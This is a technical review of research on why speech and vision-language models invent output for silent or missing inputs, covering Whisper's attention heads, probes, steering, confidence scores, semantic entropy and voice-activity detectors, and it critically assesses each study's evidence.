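Steering and projection change the vector along a chosen direction. Steering the example vector (3, 4) by −2 along (1, 0) gives (1, 4), and projecting that direction out gives (0, 4). If the model then writes something different, the direction can influence its output, which is stronger evidence than a probe reading. But a very large change can push the network into a state that no real input produces, so researchers often compare the effect with that of random directions.

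### Whisper's internal signal for speech

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on 800 recordings, half speech and half other sounds, focusing on non-speech sounds that Whisper large-v3 transcribes as coherent words. In decoder layers 10 to 28, the probes distinguished speech from non-speech without error. So even when Whisper transcribed noise as words, its decoder contained enough information to separate that noise from speech.

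The source of the information is less clear. The probes read the vector at the last token, after the decoder had written the transcript. Whisper's invented text is often a stock phrase, so a probe could be detecting a phrase such as "Thank you for watching" rather than the absence of a voice. The speech and the noise also came from different collections, which may differ in recording quality. Probing the vector before the decoder writes the first word would be a better test, as would comparing the probes with a classifier given only the transcript.

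Whisper has a no-speech marker meant to flag audio without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the marker's probability often stays low when Whisper invents text. They trained classifiers on the encoder's activations to predict which clips without speech would yield text. A linear classifier could separate these clips from those that yielded none, and it did so better in deeper layers.

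The encoder's output had to differ between the groups, because without random sampling that output fully determines the transcript. The new finding is that the difference is simple enough for a linear classifier to detect. But Aparin and colleagues labelled the clips using Whisper's own no-speech and log-probability scores, so their classifiers predict when Whisper's filter will fail. They don't show that the encoder correctly represents whether a clip contains speech and that the decoder then fails to use that information.

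### The attention heads behind invented text

Each of the 32 layers in Whisper's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, which pass information between the tokens written so far. For Calm-Whisper, Wang and colleagues ran large-v3 on the UrbanSound8K clips, switching off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time from 0 to 19. Switching off head 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30%. They then switched off combinations of the most influential heads and measured word error rates on LibriSpeech's "clean" and harder "other" test sets.

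| Heads switched off | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| none, after retraining 1, 6 and 11 | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

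Wang and colleagues conclude that heads 1, 6 and 11 account for over 75% of the hallucinations. That figure is the drop in the hallucination rate, in percentage points, when all three are switched off. The heads' effects aren't additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than switching off head 1 alone, and switching off head 0 as well as the three gave a higher rate than switching off only the three.

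The phrase "three heads" also understates the change to the decoder. Each number appears to stand for one head in every layer, so the change covers 96 of 640 heads. The paper describes 12 of the other head numbers as robust to noise because the hallucination rate rose without them. But the model had already produced text for all but three of the 8,732 clips, so the rate had almost no room to rise.

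For the last row of the table, the researchers retrained only heads 1, 6 and 11, using 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. This removed most of the invented text and barely changed the word error rates, whereas retraining the whole decoder the same way destroyed its ability to transcribe speech. Changing these three heads is therefore enough to suppress most of the invented text, but to show that they are special, the researchers would also have needed to retrain three other heads for comparison.

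Repetitive loops seem to depend on different parts of the model than text generated over silence does. Glazer and colleagues intervened on the decoder while it transcribed 102 recordings of speech that tend to make Whisper loop. Changing self-attention made no measurable difference. Changing cross-attention, through which the decoder receives the audio, had a large effect. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and targeting a single head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. A fix for text generated over silence may therefore do little for loops.

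### Projecting away the difference between text and silence

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* presents a method that needs no retraining. It starts with environmental sounds and sorts them by whether Whisper wrote text for them or correctly produced none. It pairs clips from the two groups, subtracts one decoder vector from the other, and finds the few directions that capture most of the differences. During transcription, it removes those directions from the decoder's vector h:

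h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the directions, hBᵀ measures how far h extends along each of them, and α sets how much of h's component along them to remove. With h = (3, 4), B = (1, 0) and α = 1, the result is (0, 4). For large-v3, the method removes four directions in decoder layer 28.

The always-on version applies the projection for every recording. A gated version first runs Whisper normally and applies it only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

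| Large-v3 | Unmodified | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, ESC-50 | 44.25% | 1.50% | 8.38% |
| Hallucination rate, UrbanSound8K | 76.08% | 0.87% | 2.74% |
| Hallucination rate, part of FSD50K | 21.35% | 0.18% | 1.15% |
| Speech clips rejected, clean | 0.04% | 10.50% | 2.86% |
| Speech clips rejected, other | 0.00% | 11.47% | 1.40% |
| Word error rate, clean | 4.06% | 12.95% | 6.17% |
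| Word error rate, other | 5.87% | 13.13% | 6.57% |

Out of 1,000 clips of clear speech, the always-on version would delete about 105 and the gated version about 29, while unmodified Whisper would delete fewer than one. The share of speech lost depends on the model. With Whisper medium, even the gated version rejected 9.97% of the harder speech clips.

The projection works by raising the no-speech probability, which makes the software discard the text. It therefore improves detection but may not stop the decoder from writing. Four directions out of 1,280 evidently keep the no-speech probability low for many noises. They seem to do the same for real speech, since removing them makes Whisper reject some of it. Perhaps they mainly represent how much a recording resembles speech, and Whisper writes text for the noises that resemble it most. If so, the invented text on these clips would come partly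 from misclassifying noise as speech, rather than from the decoder writing text despite a correct detection.

Aparin and colleagues instead steered the encoder using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. By weakening features that predicted text and strengthening those that predicted none, they cut the share of non-speech clips that passed Whisper's filter from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small version. They describe the loss of accuracy on speech as small. Steering with these features worked better than steering along the average difference between the two groups of clips, which *AudioSAE* (2026) had used as a baseline.

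### Losing the audio does not always produce fluent text

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested whether damaging a recogniser's encoder produces fluent invented sentences, as would be expected if a lack of evidence always let the prior take over. They used two recognisers that differ from Whisper in design: a CTC model, which labels each moment of sound directly and can output a blank, and a transducer, which also keeps track of the text it has written.

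Researchers skipped one block of a speech recognition encoder at a time by passing its input straight to the next stage. Skipping a middle block had little effect, but skipping the last one made nearly every CTC transcript, and most of the transducer's, diverge completely from the speech. The CTC model mostly produced garble, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the transducer repeated itself or collapsed 98% of the time. A language model judged 354 transcripts from the experiments and classed none as fluent invention.

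The figure of 354 makes the result look stronger than it is. Under the study's sampling plan, only about 120 of those transcripts came from skipping the last block, and zero out of 120 is compatible with a true rate of 2% or 3%. About 120 others were controls with a middle block skipped, nearly all of which stayed on topic, and the rest came from disrupting the transducer's memory of its own text.

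Sayed and colleagues conclude that a model must lose its connection to the audio to invent fluent content, but that this loss alone is not enough. The first claim follows from their definition of a hallucination, and the experiment supports the second. However, removing a block puts the network in a state that no recording produces, much like the state of the EEG decoder SemKey when it was given random numbers and wrote gibberish. A silent recording passes through an intact encoder and may have a quite different effect.

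Glazer and colleagues ran a similar test on Whisper. For 400 speech recordings, they passed vectors from intermediate encoder layers to the decoder, as if the encoder had stopped early. With vectors from layers 0 to 22, Whisper mostly wrote nothing or isolated punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it occasionally wrote fluent text that began like the recording and then departed from it, so that "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Later layers produced repetitive loops, and only the last two gave correct transcripts.

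They repeated this with Qwen2-Audio, which combines the unchanged encoder from Whisper large-v3 with a much larger language model as its decoder. When given vectors from earlier layers, it produced "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, regardless of their language. It produced the same sentence for a wordless clip in the HalluAudio tests. Since the two systems share an encoder, the sentence must come from the rest of Qwen2-Audio and its training.

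This is some of the most direct evidence that a model falls back on particular training examples when its input becomes unreadable. Whisper's blank transcripts matter just as much because they show that a decoder can write nothing when it receives unreadable vectors. Whisper invented fluent text only when some of the speech got through.

### Whether image models form a false picture

*Mirage Probes* examines two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, for signs of two possible causes of mirages. One is a "spurious image", an internal stand-in for the missing picture. The other is a "textual bias", made up of learned links between questions and answers.

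GPT-4o-mini wrote four paraphrases of each benchmark question, and the models answered every version with and without the image. The paper labels an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. It labels the answer as non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, said it was uncertain or needed an image. When versions of the same question produced both labels, the paper pairs an answer of each kind. Both answers in a pair are about the same image and respond to nearly the same wording, so a probe has less opportunity to rely on the topic or style of the question.

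The table shows how accurately three classifiers trained on such pairs recovered the labels. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and benchmark | Probe on activations with the image | Classifier that reads only text | Probe on the change caused by the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
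| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The ordinary probes beat the text classifier in every row, though sometimes by very little. The signal is clearest on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

The much stronger results in the last column may largely reflect how the paper defines its labels. This probe subtracts the model's activations without the image from those with it, and both sets include the model's own response. The paper labels an answer mirage-like when the responses with and without the image nearly match. Matching responses tend to have similar activations, so the probe may just be detecting that similarity.

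A more basic weakness is that an answer can be labeled mirage-like even when the model used the image. For example, a model might answer "broken" when a wrist X-ray is missing, and give the same answer after correctly reading a real X-ray of a broken wrist. The second answer would then be labeled mirage-like. *Mirage Probes* acknowledges that its labels are heuristic and its findings correlational.

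The evidence for two kinds of mirage comes from differences between benchmarks. The paper measures how much the wording of a question helps a model that has no image:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the wording raised the log probability of the correct answer by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which means it typically multiplied the probability by about 3.3 if the logarithms are natural. On VQA-RAD the average change was −0.41, which made the correct answer about a third less probable. Because the wording helps so little on VQA-RAD, the paper suggests that mirages there mostly come from false images inside the model.

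This doesn't follow, because wording can lead a model to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one, and PHI measures only right answers. One of the paper's tests also failed to support the idea. If the other two benchmarks mix both kinds of mirage, separating the questions that seem to need the image from those that don't should make each kind easier to detect. But probes trained on the separated questions reached only 58% to 61%. The paper's explanation is that the model may not need the image to answer a question that seems to require it.

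A more direct experiment would use real X-rays to find a direction for "fracture" in the model's activations. Researchers could then check whether that direction becomes active when the X-ray is missing, and remove it by projection to see whether the model stops describing a fracture. If the answer stayed the same with that direction absent, the model would probably be answering from the wording of the question.

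### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Google's Gemma 2 models respond to missing knowledge by asking them about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that are active almost only on known names and others that are active almost only on unknown ones. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and both respond to names in all four categories.

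They then strengthened the unknown-name feature while asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, and the model refused to answer almost every time. The change was large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Their second test is more convincing because it added nothing to the residual stream. They altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction, and refusals became much rarer, so the model evidently relies on that direction when it refuses. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

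The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In later layers, certain attention heads copy facts from the name's position to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread how similar features lead to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which features activate or inhibit others when a user asks which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, a name the model doesn't recognise:

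1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is about.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default and which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The question about sport activates features that favour naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them and the model apologises.

The name "Michael Jordan" also activates features specific to Jordan, which activate "known answer" features. Those inhibit the features that produce the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

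Steering mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse to answer about Jordan. Most of the interesting effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

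The default refusal appears to come from the training that follows pretraining. Without the chat format, the same model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model still has its pretrained tendency to guess, but the later training added a mechanism that usually blocks it.

The block can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers inhibited these features enough, the model declined to answer. This may help explain why language models invent citations for well-known authors.

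It might also help explain why models answer questions about missing inputs. A question about "this chest X-ray" contains no unfamiliar name, so a mechanism that responds to such names would not activate. Neither study tested missing images or incomplete problems, so this is only a guess.

### Unsolvable problems that models answer anyway

Liu and colleagues looked inside five reasoning models for a signal that a problem was unanswerable. They trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems and averaged each probe's predictions over the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the models reasoned, and most probes ended above 80%. On an even mix of problems, a probe with 80% accuracy must identify at least 60% of the unanswerable ones, but three of the five models abstained on fewer than 40% of them.

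The researchers also interrupted the models' reasoning at the word "wait" or at a blank line and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems where a model had run out of tokens, it correctly answered "I don't know" at such a point. In a separate test, the models could often explain why a problem was unanswerable when asked. But a model can infer from that request that something is wrong with the problem. Making the same request about answerable problems would show how often a model invents a flaw.

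Liu and colleagues found that, at the stopping points, the models were less confident in "I don't know" on problems they went on to answer than on problems where they finally abstained. In these failures, the models seem to have had a weak signal that the problem was flawed and a stronger tendency to answer, which is a less dramatic explanation than the paper's description of them as erring "knowingly".

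Software can sometimes act on the signal when the model doesn't. Liu and colleagues used the probe to decide when to interrupt the model and add an instruction that steers it towards abstaining. On SUM's unanswerable problems, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by one or two percentage points.

Later tests found less benefit. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried the method on the newer Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, with a prompt that already told the model to stop if information was missing. Abstention accuracy was 79.4% without the probe and 79.2% with it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question. The probe did this nearly as well as a system with the true labels,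 but the models performed no better on their tasks. A probe can add little if the model already acts on the same information, and asking at the right time helps only if the model uses the reply well.

### Whether models "know" that evidence is missing

A high probe score is weak support for this claim if the wording of a question reveals its label. On SelfAware, a common test that mixes answerable questions with ones nobody can answer, probes score 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that most of this signal is available from the surface text, because the two kinds of question come from different sources. A probe could score nearly as high by detecting an activation that represents "philosophical question", even if nothing in the model represents whether an answer exists.

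Other gaps between activations and output remain after such checks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered yes to all 1,200 questions in a test where half the correct answers were no. Its accuracy was 50%, yet a probe on its activations classified 89.8% of the questions correctly. A probe limited to the candidate answers scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full version, so partial text explained only some of this result. In this case, the activations contained information about the correct answers that someone relying on the model's output would not get.

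Detecting a property and influencing it can also require different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared many directions in three language models while holding side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the property was not the one that best changed the output. The same difference appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. A direction with excellent probe accuracy may therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

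They also steered the models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. To sort the errors by confidence, they sampled five more answers to each question. A wrong answer counted as uncertain if it came up again at most twice, and as confident if it came up at least four times. Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. Either the models have little internal doubt to amplify when they make confident errors, or the steering was too weak to overcome a strong preference for one answer. Stronger steering could help distinguish these explanations, but it would also change the model's behaviour on unrelated text.

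## Whether confidence scores and detectors can tell a model to stay silent

Software can make a system abstain without changing the model. It gives each output a confidence score, releases the output if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise returns nothing. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) traces the idea from Chow's work on the reject option to Geifman and El-Yaniv's study of deep classifiers. That study describes each threshold by its coverage and its selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are wrong.

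A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered inputs against the share of inputs answered, across all thresholds. With a useful confidence score, the error rate falls as the system answers fewer inputs. A flat curve means the system discards right and wrong answers at the same rate, so abstaining doesn't lower the error rate.

### Ten clips and two thresholds

Suppose a recogniser transcribes seven clips of speech and three of silence.

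| Clip | Audio | Confidence | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | speech | 0.97 | right |
| 2 | speech | 0.95 | right |
| 3 | silence | 0.92 | "Thank you for watching" |
| 4 | speech | 0.90 | right |
| 5 | speech | 0.84 | right |
| 6 | speech | 0.75 | misheard |
| 7 | speech | 0.70 | right |
| 8 | silence | 0.60 | invented |
| 9 | speech | 0.55 | right |
| 10 | silence | 0.30 | invented |

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among released transcripts | False abstention |
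|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 90% | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The higher threshold removes more errors but also deletes three clips of speech, two of which the recogniser had transcribed correctly. Neither threshold removes the sign-off in clip 3. That would require a threshold above 0.92, which would leave only two transcripts.

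A common summary of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Here the right transcript scores higher in 17 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. The AUROC and the curve depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring all ten scores would change their calibration but not the AUROC or the curve.

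### Scores that Whisper already computes

Whisper's average token probability is often high for stock phrases, even when the first word is improbable. Suppose that over silence Whisper gives "Thank" a probability of 0.2, and gives the phrase's other three words and the end marker 0.95 each. Those four likely tokens raise the average log-probability to −0.36, equivalent to 0.70 per token and far above Whisper's cut-off of −1, so the average doesn't reflect how improbable it was to start writing at all.

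The no-speech probability is meant to flag audio without speech, but Aparin and colleagues found that large-v3's output for 96% of the UrbanSound8K clips passed Whisper's default filter. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports a lower figure for the same clips, 76%, perhaps because its algorithm rejects clips on the no-speech probability alone.

The same paper varied the no-speech threshold on unmodified Whisper. Lower thresholds discard more.

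| Version | Threshold | Non-speech clips with text | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |
| medium | 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| medium | 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| medium | 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |
| large-v3 | 0.5 | 46.0% | 0.04% |
| large-v3 | 0.6 (default) | 47.2% | 0.02% |
| large-v3 | 0.9 | 72.4% | 0.00% |

For the medium version, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 removes more than half of the invented text and rejects less than 1% of the speech clips. The paper concludes that tuning the threshold is not enough for large-v3, but it tested no threshold below 0.5, where the filter still rejected almost no speech.

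The paper's gated projection suggests that a far lower threshold would remove more invented text. The projection removed most of this text, although it changes the output only for clips with a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. Large-v3 rarely leaves a clip blank on its own, so a plain threshold of 0.05 would probably have silenced nearly all the clips that the projection did. It would also have rejected at least as much speech, and possibly much more.

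Neither score helps much when Whisper adds invented text to a transcript of real speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 large-v3 transcripts of conference calls, and human annotators had marked 23.8% of them as containing invented text. A classifier given the two scores and the compression ratio reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 23.6%. Flagging every transcript would score about 38%. The test is especially hard for the no-speech probability, because that score should be low whenever somebody is speaking.

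A network that took the decoder's internal vectors as input did much better, with an F1 of 62.1% and an AUROC of 0.85 on the test recordings. But it missed a third of the transcripts with invented text, and about four in ten of its warnings were false. Jasiński and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.90 by adding a second classifier, but that classifier compares the output with the correct transcript, which isn't available when a system is in use.

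### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to get a score is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, first groups answers that mean the same thing, using a second model to judge whether each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

If a model never learned someone's birthday, ten samples might give ten different dates, and the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If nine samples agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is zero. A system using this score abstains when the entropy is high.

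This works for the birthday because the model's prior is spread over many dates, but it fails when the prior is narrow. The imaginary wrist model from earlier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the X-ray is missing, so ten samples will all be "yes" about 35% of the time. They would agree just as often for any other patient whose X-ray was missing. Low entropy shows that the model's answers are concentrated, but not that the input concentrated them.

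In the extreme case, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error, the original answer is wrong and all 15 further samples mean the same thing as it. Drawing more samples can't expose such an error. Changing the prompt may not help either, since *HACK* (2025) found that high-certainty hallucinations recur across prompts more than other hallucinations do. High-certainty hallucinations are also common. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), 10% to 40% of hallucinations were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, although the models had the knowledge to answer correctly.

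For pictures, Miah and colleagues measured how well agreement between answers distinguishes a valid image from a blank or wrong one. With 11 answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.606. A version that compares wording instead of meaning reached 0.635, and consistency across four paraphrases of the question reached 0.550. These figures for mirages are barely better than chance, which is 0.5. They argue that signals measured on the output cannot recover evidence that the input never contained. This goes too far as a general rule, because a model's answers do disagree when it doesn't know someone's birthday.

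### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence rating. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol rated 123 answers at 90 or above, with an average rating of 98.5, but only 82.9% of them were right. Across the six labs, releasing only answers rated 80 or above would still have released 72% of the wrong ones. No model abstained, though the scoring gave them no reason to.

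Models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In the usual right-or-wrong form of the score, a model that always stated 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.103 and tended to understate its confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

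A model's decision to abstain also gives some information about whether its answer is wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares models' answers with their later decisions to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained more often on questions they had answered wrongly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 22.8% of the questions it had answered wrongly and 7.1% of those it had answered correctly. Withholding the answers to those questions would lower the error rate among the answers it gives only from 68% to 64%.

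Instead of a number in words, software can ask for a separate judgement of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this as P(True), the probability a model gives to the statement that a proposed answer is correct. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a simple version. The model answers, the software asks "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and the score comes from the probabilities of the next token:

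confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. Xie and colleagues used this score for mathematics and trivia. For classification tasks, they used the probabilities of the answer labels. Five open models had average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 across seven benchmarks. At an AUROC of 0.8, the wrong answer gets the higher confidence in one of every five pairs of right and wrong answers.

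Results are worse on questions about tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found nearly flat curves for self-evaluation and advises against using either stated confidence or P(True) to decide when to abstain in high-stakes work. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model whose stated confidence was informative (AUROC 0.812), but its P(True) score was at chance (0.507).

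A self-check has a weakness on low-evidence inputs, because the same model judges the answer from the same input. If the model has processed a blank recording as speech, it may repeat the mistake when it checks its answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites work by Kamath and colleagues in which a separate calibrator, trained to predict a model's errors, did better when its training included examples from outside the usual domain. By the same logic, the data used to tune a confidence score for speech should include silent clips.

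### What post-training does to confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that follows pretraining. Xie and colleagues explain why with the training objectives. Take a question on which, as far as the model can tell, "yes" is right 60% of the time. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both favour a probability of 0.6 for "yes". Now suppose reinforcement learning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says "yes" with probability p earns on average

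0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which keeps rising until p reaches 1. The common algorithms limit the size of each update, but the reward still pushes the model towards certainty. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers has a similar effect, according to Xie and colleagues, because it rewards widening the gap between the two.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B, a model whose final training stage was reinforcement learning. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.163. Supervised fine-tuning on data that included the model's own correct answers reduced the error to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. More reinforcement learning or preference training made the scores less reliable. The fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

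Reinforcement learning from human feedback may also reward a confident tone directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it, which could make self-checks less reliable.

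Post-training can also distort agreement. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites findings that post-training can collapse a model's range of outputs, so repeated samples agree more than they should. In the paper's own comparison of two old models, Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to question wording than its base version.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than a bad ranking of answers by confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, but only 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities after a correction step. Current models' confidence can therefore identify some likely errors on ordinary questions, if someone sets the threshold from measured results instead of taking "98% sure" literally. These studies don't test silent recordings or blank pictures, where a high probability may reflect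 only the prior.

### Voice detectors

A voice activity detector is a separate program that estimates the probability that each short frame of audio contains speech. Software can cut out the stretches without speech before the recogniser runs. Because the detector writes no text, a prior over phrases can't affect its output, but it can still classify noise as speech.

Published results on pure noise vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for version 5 of Silero, a popular detector, on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. At that rate, nearly four noise clips in ten would reach the recogniser. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* tested WhisperX, a program that runs a detector in front of Whisper. Averaged over three collections of non-speech sounds, WhisperX produced text for 5.2% of clips, compared with 47.2% for large-v3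 with its default threshold. WhisperX rejected none of the LibriSpeech clips, and the word error rate on the clean set was 2.67% with it and 4.06% without it. The 61% figure is for the detector alone, while the 5.2% figure is for the whole system, and the detectors' settings may also have differed.

Clear read speech is easy for a detector. In *Window Size Matters*, Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed LibriSpeech recordings with nine kinds of noise and scored detectors frame by frame. With 30-millisecond frames, Silero had an AUROC of 0.920 and a newer detector, TEN, had 0.917, while a detector based only on loudness had 0.759. But when a babble of other voices was louder than the speaker, TEN fell to 0.509. Silero fell to 0.627 with 20-millisecond frames, probably because the test software padded them with silence to reach the length Silero needs. A company that made the same mistake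 could conclude that Silero doesn't work.

Faint singing is also hard to detect. In *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026), two annotators with musical training checked Silero's decisions on 120 clips of music. Silero was right on 85.8% of them, but in a group of 30 where it had found only traces of a voice, it missed vocals in ten. A recogniser that received only the audio Silero marked as voice would miss those lyrics.

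A detector and a list of stock phrases catch different errors. Zolkepli's phrase list matched only about half of what Whisper large-v3 wrote for real clips without detectable speech. The Silero detector had selected those clips, so running it before Whisper would have blocked them all. A phrase list can still catch a sign-off in a clip that the detector wrongly lets through.

### Matching the picture to the question

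For images, the equivalent check asks whether a picture fits the question. The detector built by Miah and colleagues sorts each input into one of three classes: related, real but unrelated, and blank or noise. The system releases an answer only for related inputs. The paper lists five signals, although the last is really a classifier that combines the others:

- statistics of the pixels, which reveal blank or noisy pictures
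- a rough sorting of pictures into medical and natural ones
- the match between question and picture at successive layers of CLIP, a network trained to pair images with text
- the answering model's own classification of the picture
- a classifier that combines these features into a decision

The new part of the detector is its layer-by-layer match between picture and question. CLIP divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. The detector compares these vectors with a vector for the question and averages the ten closest matches in each layer. If the picture is relevant, the match should grow stronger in the later layers. The final score combines that growth with the overall similarity of picture and question, and needs no training on labelled examples.

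This method alone classified 83.5% of inputs correctly, and the invalid pictures it let through made up 7.5% of all inputs (the mirage rate). Adding the other signals raised accuracy to 84.5% to 88.4% and lowered the mirage rate to 5.9% to 7.2%, depending on the answering model. As a share of invalid pictures only, these lower mirage rates are about 8% to 10%, compared with at least 76% without the detector.

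False abstentions are harder to see. The best version made mistakes on 11.6% of inputs, and invalid pictures it let through accounted for 6.4 of those percentage points. It recognised blank pictures almost perfectly, so most of the remaining 5.2 points must be valid pictures it rejected. Valid pictures made up a quarter of the test, so it rejected up to 21% of them. The same calculation gives up to 36% for the layer-by-layer method alone. In a stricter setting, which the paper describes as 80% coverage, mirages fell from 24–28% to 13–17%, but the system answered only 50–63% of the questions with valid pictures.

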